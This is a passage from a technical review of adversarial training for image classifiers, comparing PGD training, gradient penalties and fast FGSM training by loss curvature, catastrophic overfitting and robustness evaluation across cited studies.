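Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report numbers for PGD training on a much larger network. They used a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared a standard-trained network with two robust ones, both started from a standard-trained checkpoint. They trained one on three-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255, and the other only on unperturbed images, with a gradient penalty proportional to $\|g\|_1$ in its loss.

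The table combines their results. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one without gradients. The standard deviation across images follows each mean.

| | Standard | Gradient penalty | PGD, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 0.00% | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| Length of input gradient | 28.7 ± 93.8 | 0.31 ± 0.67 | 0.31 ± 0.44 |
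| Spectral norm of Hessian | 10⁶ ± 10⁷ | 0.79 ± 3.25 | 0.75 ± 1.71 |
| Normalised curvature | 10⁴ ± 10⁵ | 2.15 ± 1.72 | 2.17 ± 1.83 |
| Linearity error (× 10⁻⁶) | 3,550 ± 26,900 | 18.6 ± 165 | 8.2 ± 50.8 |

In both robust networks, the mean normalised curvature (the Hessian norm divided by the gradient's length) is more than 1,000 times smaller than in the standard-trained network. Rescaling the loss would not change this ratio, so the drop does not merely reflect a smaller loss scale. The network has smooth activations, so its Hessian can also reflect downward curvature.

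The factor of several thousand applies to the averages and may be very different for a typical image. In the standard-trained network, the standard deviation is ten times the mean, and a few images can dominate such a mean. For example, if 1% of the images had a normalised curvature of a million and the rest had none, the mean would be 10⁴ and the standard deviation about 10⁵, as in the table. The real distribution is surely less extreme.

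The linearity error is less affected by this problem because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also averaged its logarithm. To compute the error, they draw two random perturbations within the budget and a random point on the line between them, then square the difference between the loss at that point and the linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends. The average base-10 logarithm falls from −4.57 under standard training to −6.84 under PGD training, which means the geometric mean of the error falls by a factor of about 190.

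The PGD-trained network has the higher normalised curvature of the two robust ones, 2.17 against 2.15, but this gap is not evidence that PGD training is biased towards high curvature. It is also the only sense in which the comparison finds more curvature after PGD training. Each mean is taken over 3,200 images and has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.02 is well within the noise. An image-by-image comparison could be more precise, since both networks processed the same images, but the paper reports only the spread for each network separately. Even a precise difference would come from a single network of each kind, and a new random seed could easily change it by more than 0.02. The order was reversed on a separate sample of 1,000 images, with a rougher estimate of the Hessian norm.

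The difference in linearity error is much more certain. The PGD-trained network's mean error is less than half that of the gradient-penalised network, and with 10,000 images the difference is about six standard errors. So the networks are equally curved at the image, but the PGD-trained one is closer to linear over the whole box.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues confirmed this by moving each image gradually towards the result of a five-step PGD attack. Away from the original image, the normalised curvature, gradient and loss of the gradient-penalised network rose well above those of the PGD-trained one. They suggest that the gradient penalty overfits to unperturbed images. The penalty acts only at those images, so a network can satisfy it with a loss that is flat there but steeper a short distance away, where PGD training places its examples.

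The accuracies fit this explanation. The PGD-trained network leads the gradient-penalised network by 0.42 points when the attack budget is 1/255, by 1.18 points at 2/255 and by 4.54 points at 4/255. The gaps at the two smaller budgets may also be small because the PGD-trained network was trained only for 4/255. On CIFAR-10, with another architecture and a budget of 8/255, the PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 42.05% under AutoAttack, against 39.60% for the gradient-penalised network, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 69.81% against 77.74%. The paper reports no curvature measurements for these CIFAR-10 networks.

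Both robust networks are only relatively flat. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. Over that distance, a normalised curvature of 2.17 would let the gradient change by up to 13 times its own length if the curvature stayed constant and the attack moved in the worst direction. Real attacks don't meet those conditions exactly, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient grew considerably along the attack path in both robust networks.

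The comparison also depends on smooth activations, because this kind of gradient penalty at full strength is not a usable baseline for ReLU networks. When the same team trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, the gradient penalty gave 60.34% clean and 30.00% robust accuracy with GeLU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but only 16.94% and 6.82% with ReLU units. PGD training worked with both, reaching 32.64% robust accuracy with GeLU and 31.60% with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to the kinks in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps, so gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a penalty on it.

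### A curvature bound for every possible input

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) comes closest to an outright claim of high curvature, stating that networks trained with PGD "have high curvature as well". The claim concerns the margin $f$, the score of the correct class minus that of the runner-up, rather than the loss. The networks are small MNIST classifiers with two to four fully connected layers and sigmoid activations. The paper compares them with low-curvature networks of the same kind, trained with an explicit penalty on a curvature bound.

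Singla and Feizi needed this bound for a robustness certificate, a distance within which no perturbation at all can change the label. Finding the nearest point $x$ where $f(x) = 0$ is hard, because $f$ can rise and fall in complicated ways. Their method replaces it with an easier problem:

1. Choose a number $\eta > 0$ and minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \eta f(x)$ over all $x$, where $x_0$ is the original image.
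2. At the nearest point of the decision boundary, the second term is zero. The minimum is therefore at most half the squared distance to the boundary, and any minimum gives a distance that is certainly safe.
3. To be sure of finding the minimum, keep the sum bowl-shaped. The first term curves upward by exactly 1 in every direction. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian of $f$ exceeds $K$ in size anywhere, then $\eta f$ cannot cancel this as long as $\eta \le 1/K$.
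4. Search over the permitted values of $\eta$ for the best certificate. If the minimum lies exactly on the boundary, the certificate is the true distance.

A large $K$ restricts $\eta$ to a very small range. Setting $x = x_0$ shows that the minimum in step 1 is at most $\eta f(x_0)$, so the certified distance is at most $\sqrt{2 f(x_0)/K}$. For a margin of 10, this limit is 1.4 when $K$ is 10 and 0.008 when $K$ is 340,000. A large $K$ therefore makes the certified distance very small, whether the network is highly curved or the bound on its curvature is loose.

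The bound comes from the weights alone. In a network with one hidden layer, let $W$ be the first weight matrix and $v_j$ the weight of hidden unit $j$ in the margin. The Hessian of the margin is $W^\top D W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are $v_j$ times the second derivative of the sigmoid at that unit. That derivative never exceeds about 0.096 in size, so

$$\|\nabla^2 f\| \le 0.096\,\|W\|^2 \max_j |v_j|$$

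For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi use a somewhat tighter version. For deeper ones, they multiply the layers' worst cases together, although there may be no single image that produces all of them at once.

To see how loose the bound is, they compared it with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they found at any test image, averaged over pairs of classes. They tabulate both figures for networks trained against their own attack, which solves a similar convex problem. For PGD-trained networks, they show the figures only in a graph with a logarithmic axis.

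| Layers | Penalty on $K$ | Largest eigenvalue at test images | Upper bound $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 7.2 | 72 |
| 3 | no | 19.2 | 3,295 |
| 4 | no | 87.0 | 343,582 |
| 4 | yes | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Without a penalty, the bound is 10 times the largest measured value with two layers and almost 4,000 times with four. Most of the bound's growth with depth comes from multiplying worst cases. Some of the curvature is real, however, because the value of 87 was measured at test images, and the penalty reduced it by a factor of about 50.

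The next table compares the curvature certificates for PGD training with those for standard training and with certificates from CROWN, an older method that bounds a network's slopes instead of its curvature. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a curvature certificate greater than 0.5.

| Layers | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Mean curvature certificate | Mean CROWN certificate |
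|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 76.28% | 54.17% | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 2 | PGD | 96.26% | 93.37% | 0.827 | 0.376 |
| 3 | Standard | 85.19% | 0.00% | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 3 | PGD | 96.14% | 0.00% | 0.073 | 0.296 |
| 4 | Standard | 83.27% | 0.00% | 0.0045 | 0.195 |
| 4 | PGD | 96.26% | 0.00% | 0.0066 | 0.254 |

The four-layer PGD-trained network withstands the attack on 96% of the test images but has a certified accuracy of zero. CROWN's certificate is also valid and is on average 39 times as large, so the curvature certificate underestimates the safe distance by at least that factor. Singla and Feizi used the penalty and their own attack to raise the mean curvature certificate of a four-layer network to 1.06, and clean accuracy fell by one point.

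PGD training does slightly better than standard training in every row. The certificates also depend on the size of the margin, so they don't measure curvature alone, but they suggest that PGD training leaves the bound of a deep network about as large as it was. This is expected because the PGD objective rewards a low loss near the training images and has no term for the product of the weight norms.

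### The spread across images

A single bound for all inputs is misleading partly because curvature varies between inputs. In 2020, Mustafa and colleagues computed the spectral norm of the margin's Hessian at each image in their evaluation set, using a convolutional network they had trained on MNIST without any defence. The distribution had a heavy right tail, meaning a minority of the images had much higher curvature than the rest. They concluded that any bound large enough for those images is loose for most others.

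They also tested the common shortcut of measuring curvature only along the gradient. For many images, this gave a value well below the true norm. If we take the average alignments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at face value, the shortcut could miss more than half of the curvature of a standard-trained network, but no more than a tenth for an adversarially trained one. It would then understate how much adversarial training reduces curvature.

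Mustafa and colleagues found the tail in a network with no defence, so it is not evidence about PGD training. The ImageNet results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that PGD-trained networks also have a tail. The Hessian norm of their PGD-trained network has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1.71. Because the norm cannot be negative, a standard deviation this large relative to the mean requires some values far above the mean. The gradient-penalised network has an even larger standard deviation of 3.25. When the Hessian norm is divided by the gradient's length, the standard deviation falls below the mean in both networks, so the images with the largest Hessians tend to have the largest gradients.

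Large gradients are also a sign of vulnerability. In a publicly available adversarially trained Swin Transformer, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a mean $\|g\|_1$ of 11 for images on which a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 for images on which it succeeded. Their own PGD-trained network had its largest gradients mostly on images that it misclassified even without an attack. An average over all test images therefore combines a majority with small gradients and a smaller group on which training did not make the network robust.

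### Curvature of paths through a representation

Another line of work uses "curvature" for a property of a network's activations rather than its loss. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) feed a video to a network frame by frame and record the activations of one layer. Each frame becomes a point, and the video becomes a path. The curvature of the path is the average angle between consecutive steps. If three frames map to $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, the angle is zero. If the last frame maps to $(1,1)$ instead, the angle is 90 degrees.

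Every adversarially trained image classifier had lower path curvature at its output layer than its standard-trained counterpart, and most had paths straighter than the video's path in pixel space. Among ResNet-50 networks trained with PGD under a limit on the largest pixel change, those with larger limits had straighter paths.

Path curvature does not involve the loss, the label or any derivative with respect to the image. A layer that copies its input has a Hessian of zero, yet it reproduces every bend in the pixel path. Video frames also follow the motion of real objects, while input curvature matters for robustness mainly in the directions an attacker would choose. The finding is consistent with the Hessian measurements, but it can neither confirm nor contradict them.

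### Reconciling the measurements

Much of the apparent conflict between a small loss Hessian and a large margin Hessian disappears once one is written in terms of the other. For two classes and a smooth network, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class. Differentiating the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-f})$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla^2 f$$

Where the network is confident, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the contribution of the margin's curvature to the loss's curvature. At $p = 0.99$, an eigenvalue of 87 in the margin's Hessian contributes at most 0.87 to the loss's Hessian. If an attack lowers $p$ to 0.5 and the margin's curvature stays the same, the contribution is 43.5. The loss can therefore be nearly flat at an unperturbed image and strongly curved a short distance away. This may partly explain why the curvature of the two ImageNet networks differs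 so little at the image and so much along the attack.

The choice of statistic accounts for more of the disagreement. If 99 images have a curvature of 1 and one has a curvature of 100, the mean is about 2 and the maximum is 100. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report means over test images, whereas Singla and Feizi report maxima and a bound that covers every possible input. PGD training could greatly lower the mean while hardly affecting the bound.

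Near typical images, networks trained on adversarial examples have low curvature compared with ordinarily trained networks. The PGD-trained ImageNet network has about the same curvature as its gradient-penalised counterpart at the image and is flatter further away. PGD-trained networks have high curvature only in the worst case over all inputs, and only compared with networks whose training penalised that worst-case curvature.

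None of these comparisons isolates implicit bias, because the networks had different training objectives. The two robust ImageNet networks also differ by 4.5 points in robust accuracy.

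## How does the number of attack steps change the curvature of the solution?

Using more and shorter attack steps makes it harder for a network to lower its training loss by bending the loss surface. Experiments confirm that the number of steps affects which networks training produces, but the effect is abrupt. Training with one or two steps can produce an extremely curved loss, while training with four, eight or sixteen steps produces networks that are almost equally robust.

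### From one attack step to sixteen

In 2019, Qin and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps at the usual budget of 8/255. They measured the local linearity error on the training images throughout training. They then tested the networks with a multi-targeted attack, which tries to push the score of each wrong class in turn above that of the correct class. The attack takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, and the network fails on an image if any attempt succeeds.

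| Attack steps in training | Linearity error (order of magnitude) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The loss is a negative log-probability, so a linearity error of 10 means that somewhere in the box the first-order prediction of the correct class's probability is wrong by a factor of about 22,000. The factor is only 1.1 for an error of 0.1.

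Qin and colleagues also prove that a perturbation $\delta$ in the box can change the loss by at most $|\delta^\top g| + \gamma$, where $g$ is the input gradient and $\gamma$ is the linearity error. When $\gamma$ is near 0.1, the gradient accounts for nearly all of the increase in loss an attacker can cause, but when $\gamma$ is near 10, the gradient is almost useless for predicting that increase.

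According to Qin and colleagues, the loss becomes steadily more linear as the number of steps grows. Almost all of the gain in robustness comes between two and four steps. Going from four to sixteen adds only 0.23 points, which could easily be noise if they trained one network per setting.

Each run minimises the loss at the points its own attack reaches, so changing the number of steps changes the effective objective, even though the nominal min-max loss stays the same. The comparison shows that a weak attack allows highly curved solutions, but not whether the optimiser is more likely to find them than the flatter networks that would also resist the same attack.

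### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking occurs when gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. It can protect a network only against weak attacks. When Qin and colleagues trained networks with one or two attack steps, the networks had jagged loss surfaces, and a long attack with many restarts still fooled them on every test image.

Catastrophic overfitting, the collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks, is a sudden shift into this state during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

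To track the shape of the loss, they defined gradient alignment as the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\ \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big], \qquad \eta_i \text{ uniform in } [-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the box and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD, which takes many steps, had never exceeded the loss under single-step FGSM by more than 5%.

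Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM at a random point in the box, on the theory that more varied perturbations prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this theory by moving the result of every ten-step attack to a corner of the box before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training, so the benefit came from using several steps to choose the corner and did not require perturbations from the interior of the box.

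They argue that a random start works mainly by shortening the perturbation. With the recommended step of $1.25\,\epsilon$, the average squared length is 0.79 times that of a full FGSM step, and the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the squared length. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% reached with the random start, while a full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%. All three figures come from runs stopped early, before robust accuracy could collapse. At a budget of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse, and robust accuracy without early stopping was zero.

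### How one filter can make a network nonlinear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in each small patch and passes the result to a ReLU. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, which compares a pixel with its neighbours and so responds weakly to smooth areas and strongly to fine-grained noise. This filter and its outgoing weights grew much larger than the others. Setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

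The effect on the gradient is easiest to see with one filter and non-overlapping patches. Let $a_j$ be 1 if patch $j$ of the original image activates the filter and 0 if it does not, let $b_j$ be the same for the noisy image, and let $u_j$ be the outgoing weight. The cosine between the two gradients is

$$\frac{\sum_j u_j^2\, a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2\, a_j \; \sum_j u_j^2\, b_j}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 patches with equal weights. An ordinary filter might be active on 500 patches in both the original and the noisy image, with 490 in common, which gives a cosine of 0.98. The Laplace-like filter is inactive on most patches of the original image, but noise activates nearly half of them. If it is active on 10 patches before the noise and on 500 after, including the same 10, the cosine is $10/\sqrt{10 \times 500} \approx 0.14$.

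Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a wide enough single-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. One step is therefore nearly enough when FGSM training begins, and the network loses its linearity later. Their filter analysis explains how a network can become so nonlinear, but not why training increases that filter's weights. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse.

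Their remedy adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. Because this alignment is a cosine, which ignores length, the penalty acts on changes in the gradient's direction and does not directly reduce the slope. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested up to 16/255, and in additional runs at 24/255 and 32/255. Training was about three times slower than with plain FGSM. This result is better evidence than a correlation because the collapse does not occur when the loss stays close to linear, even though the attack still takes only one step.

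### A collapse in steps of 100 batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the same kind of collapse on a finer time scale. Pan trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights $w$ and a moving average of the weights, which was updated after each batch by $\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$ and so mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

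Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the single training step no longer approximated the PGD attack. With the averaged weights, accuracy under the same ten-step attack stayed between 44% and 46%.

A further run, with weights saved every 25 batches, showed that the fall in accuracy took place within 75 batches. The cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Measurements taken once per epoch miss this decline.

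During the collapse, about 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller margins for the correct class, and images failed in a similar order in an independently trained network. The damage to the weights was widespread. Restoring the most heavily changed weight tensors to their earlier values raised ten-step accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. No single component like the Laplace-like filter therefore seems responsible for the collapse in a deep network.

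Pan then measured the training loss and robustness along the straight line

$$w(\beta) = \bar{w} + \beta\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

which leads from the averaged weights to the current weights saved at the same time, and recomputed the attack at every point. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% of its level along all twelve such lines, six from before the collapse and six from after it. On the six later lines, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, most of it beyond $\beta \approx 0.6$ to $0.8$. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the averaged ones.

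Pan concludes that the weights drift. If the training loss is almost flat in some direction $v$, the expected update along $v$ is almost zero, because gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope. Batch noise can then move the weights along $v$, and the gradient does little to return them. Averaging the weights cancels much of this noise, which would explain why the averaged weights stay robust for longer.

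### Drift or reward?

The rival explanation is that training rewards the curvature. In the one-pixel example, bending the loss downwards lowers the loss after one full step even if the true maximum rises. The injected-feature experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also support the idea that curvature helps the network fit its training data.

A result from Teymourian and colleagues fits this explanation well. They attacked a collapsed network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the shorter step is normally the weaker attack. They call this epsilon overfitting. With a fixed step length, the network can learn to lower the loss around the point where the attack lands, while leaving the region between the input and that point vulnerable.

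Drift along flat directions could also leave the loss unchanged at the points the training attack finds while reducing robustness elsewhere. But it does not explain why accuracy at those points doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network. A change that large would normally mean a substantially lower FGSM loss, so the training objective would favor collapse.

Pan's flat training loss is weaker evidence against this than it appears. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.6 and shares the rest among the other classes. With ten classes, no network can get below a loss of about 1.5, while uniform guessing gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% variation in a loss of 1.9 is 0.14, roughly a third of the 0.4 that training could still remove. A variation that is small in percentage terms could therefore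 affect optimisation.

The starting point also matters because each line begins at the averaged weights, and averaging can itself lower the loss by removing noise. Training gained by collapsing if the collapsed weights are better than the current weights from 100 batches earlier, which is possible even if they are no better than the average.

The random-drift explanation also fails for plain FGSM training because its mathematics assumes that the drift has no persistent direction. Pan states that this assumption does not hold for plain FGSM, where a persistent bias gradually shifts the average too. The detailed measurements of the collapse come from plain FGSM runs. A reward for curvature would produce a persistent bias, but the bias could have other causes.

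Pan's measurements show that no high barrier in the training loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, and that the training loss gives almost no warning of the collapse. They do not show whether noise alone moves the weights, since a small but consistent downward slope in the loss could also do so. The suddenness of the collapse does not distinguish these explanations, because robustness falls mainly in the last part of each line, so even steady movement would look abrupt. A more decisive test would measure the slope of the training loss along the path of the current weights, averaged over many batches. The average should be near zero if the weights drift randomly, and consistently negative if the loss favors the movement.

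The practical remedy works under narrower conditions. Pan uses a training method that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together, and resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy against a ten-step attack falls more than 8 points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets had a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. For plain FGSM, the resets gave only 38.34%, because the averaged weights had also moved away from the robust region.

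### Setting the step from the curvature

SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, also limits the computation needed for training by fitting the length of the single attack step to the curvature. It uses the cosine between the method's two gradients, one at the start of the attack and one at its end, as a warning signal that takes almost no computation.

For a short step of length $\alpha$ along the sign vector $s$, a Taylor expansion gives

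$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hs)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where $(Hs)_\perp$ is the part of $Hs$ perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine therefore responds to curvature that turns the gradient, relative to the gradient's length. In the two-pixel example of the opening section, $g = (3,4)$ and $Hs = (8,-6)$, which are perpendicular. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.02, and the exact value is 0.019.

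In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, this cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. That gap of about 50 batches is short, but long enough for an automatic correction.

SORA's advantage was largest on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which fast methods often collapse. At a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM training reached 0.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which starts the attack with stronger random noise, reached 1.90%, and SORA reached 35.54%. The curvature estimate contributes to the result on this dataset, since accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45.56% to 17.23% when Teymourian and colleagues removed the curvature-based step length.

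The estimated limit on step length can have contributed very little on CIFAR-10, because it stayed at its maximum of 16/255 throughout training, apart from a few early batches. Teymourian and colleagues take this to mean that the loss was linear enough not to need shorter steps. SORA's random step lengths also differ from one pixel value to the next, and the method does not clip the resulting perturbation to the nominal budget. With a random start of up to 8/255, a training perturbation can reach 24/255, three times that budget. SORA's success on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to the larger and more varied perturbations.

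### Can training with several steps collapse too?

Two-step training can collapse. Qin and colleagues obtained 0% robust accuracy with it at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two steps at the same budget, setting the step size to half the budget. In their experiments, two-step training collapsed only at larger budgets, as did "free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the weights.

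Step length may explain the disagreement. Qin and colleagues specify a step size of 0.1 for the attacks used to train their main CIFAR-10 networks, but the box of allowed perturbations is only 16/255, or about 0.063, wide. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient, so the first step can move almost every pixel value to the edge of the box. If the two-step runs used the same setting, the attack mostly jumped between corners and could miss high-loss points between them. This remains a conjecture because the training schedules and architectures also differed.

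The same reasoning suggests why training is harder at large budgets. At a budget of 16/255, each step of the two-step attack is 8/255, the same length as a full FGSM step at the usual budget, where single-step training already collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the two-step collapse at 16/255 by adding their alignment penalty. Their ten-step training did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, where its steps, each one fifth of the budget, were 3.2/255 long. If only step length mattered, ten-step training should not collapse until its steps reached 7/255, at a budget of 35/255, but they did not test a budget that large.

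Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give a more formal link between budget, curvature and steps for attacks with a limited Euclidean length. If the loss curves upwards throughout the allowed ball, the worst perturbation lies on its surface and satisfies

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

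An attack can look for the solution by inserting its current $\delta$ into the right-hand side of the equation and computing a new one. According to the paper, this converges if $2\epsilon\|H\|/\|g\|$, twice the budget times the normalised curvature, is below 1. For a budget of 0.125 and a normalised curvature of 2, the value is 0.5, so each repetition should at least halve the remaining error. With the same budget and a normalised curvature of 8, the value is 2, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

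Mehouachi and Jabari also report that single-step training collapsed when perturbations were limited to 8/255 per pixel value, but not when their Euclidean length was limited to 32/255. However, a full FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, nearly 14 times the Euclidean limit. The shorter perturbations alone might therefore explain much of the difference.

Whether FGSM training collapses at a given perturbation budget also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they had found on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat these runs with other random seeds.

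These experiments show that training can collapse even with more than one attack step, but they do not show a collapse with ten or more steps of moderate length. For such training, a milder loss of linearity is the more realistic concern. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step runs, gradient alignment declined gradually, without the sudden drop seen under FGSM.

### Testing with attacks of increasing strength

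After a collapse, accuracy under the training attack is almost no indication of robustness, and accuracy under slightly stronger attacks can also be misleading. Pan found that accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, while the network failed against ten steps. Even accuracy under fifty steps can overstate robustness. One of Pan's collapsed networks had 92.58% clean accuracy and 25.62% accuracy under fifty-step PGD, but only 7.57% under AutoAttack. With the resets, the same random seed gave 80.62%, 54.43% and 50.40%, respectively.

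Weak attacks can also rank healthy networks in the wrong order of robustness. The next table compares two CIFAR-10 networks from Qin and colleagues, one trained with PGD and the other with their penalty on the linearity error. The "untargeted" attack takes 200 steps from each of 20 starting points and raises the score of the leading wrong class.

| Training | 20-step PGD | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
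|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| Linearity penalty | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

The PGD-trained network leads by 2.5 points under the weakest attack and trails by 2.3 under the strongest. Qin and colleagues suggest that some gradient masking may remain after ordinary PGD training. But most of the network's decline comes when the attack starts to try every wrong class. Even on a surface with little curvature, an untargeted attack can pursue a class that is harder to reach than another, so the decline does not directly measure masking.

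A sound test of robustness uses more steps and restarts, changes the attack's loss function, and includes a gradient-free attack. If accuracy keeps falling, the weaker attacks overestimated robustness. If it levels off, the estimate is more credible, but it is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Measurements of the loss surface cannot replace such tests. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, with twenty-step PGD at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Durgule then recorded the loss and gradient at every step of a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1.

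| | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine at the first attack step | 0.758 | 0.198 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |

The two networks' average losses at the end of the attack differed by only 0.052. We would expect similar losses, because the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the networks are about equally robust. Durgule contrasts this difference with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy, but that gap is at a budget of 0.2.

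The cosines are more informative. The network trained at 0.2 has much lower gradient alignment but is still slightly more robust at 0.1. A cosine ignores the gradient's length, so tiny ripples on a nearly flat loss surface can turn the gradient sharply without letting an attacker raise the loss much. Low alignment is therefore a reason to run stronger attacks, but it doesn't prove masking.

High alignment between the training-attack and PGD directions can be equally misleading. On validation images, one of Pan's collapsed networks still had a cosine of 0.854 between the two directions and 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD. On test images, its accuracy under fifty-step PGD was only 25.6%.

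## Why does curvature rise during training, and does the rise cause robust overfitting?

Training with ten attack steps keeps the loss from becoming as jagged as it does in catastrophic overfitting, but its curvature still rises during training. Many PGD-trained networks also lose robustness on test images late in training, a problem called robust overfitting. Experiments with altered images give good evidence that the data influence how much curvature a network develops, but the evidence that rising curvature causes robust overfitting is weaker.

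### An easy feature added to every image

It is hard to tell which features a network uses in natural photographs, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a feature of their own to CIFAR-10. They changed each image $x$ with label $y$ to

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Here $v(y)$ is a pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s, the same for every image in class $y$, and $\beta$ is its strength. The patterns vary slowly across the image, so they overlap with the smooth shading that makes up much of a natural photograph.

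Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks on these images with single-step FGSM. At a budget of $\epsilon = 6/255$, this training does not collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10. It also did not collapse when $\beta$ was far below $\epsilon$, because the network did not use the patterns, or when $\beta$ was far above $\epsilon$, because the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. When $\beta$ was close to $\epsilon$, catastrophic overfitting occurred and robust accuracy fell to zero. They got similar collapses with random patterns, with a larger network and on four other datasets.

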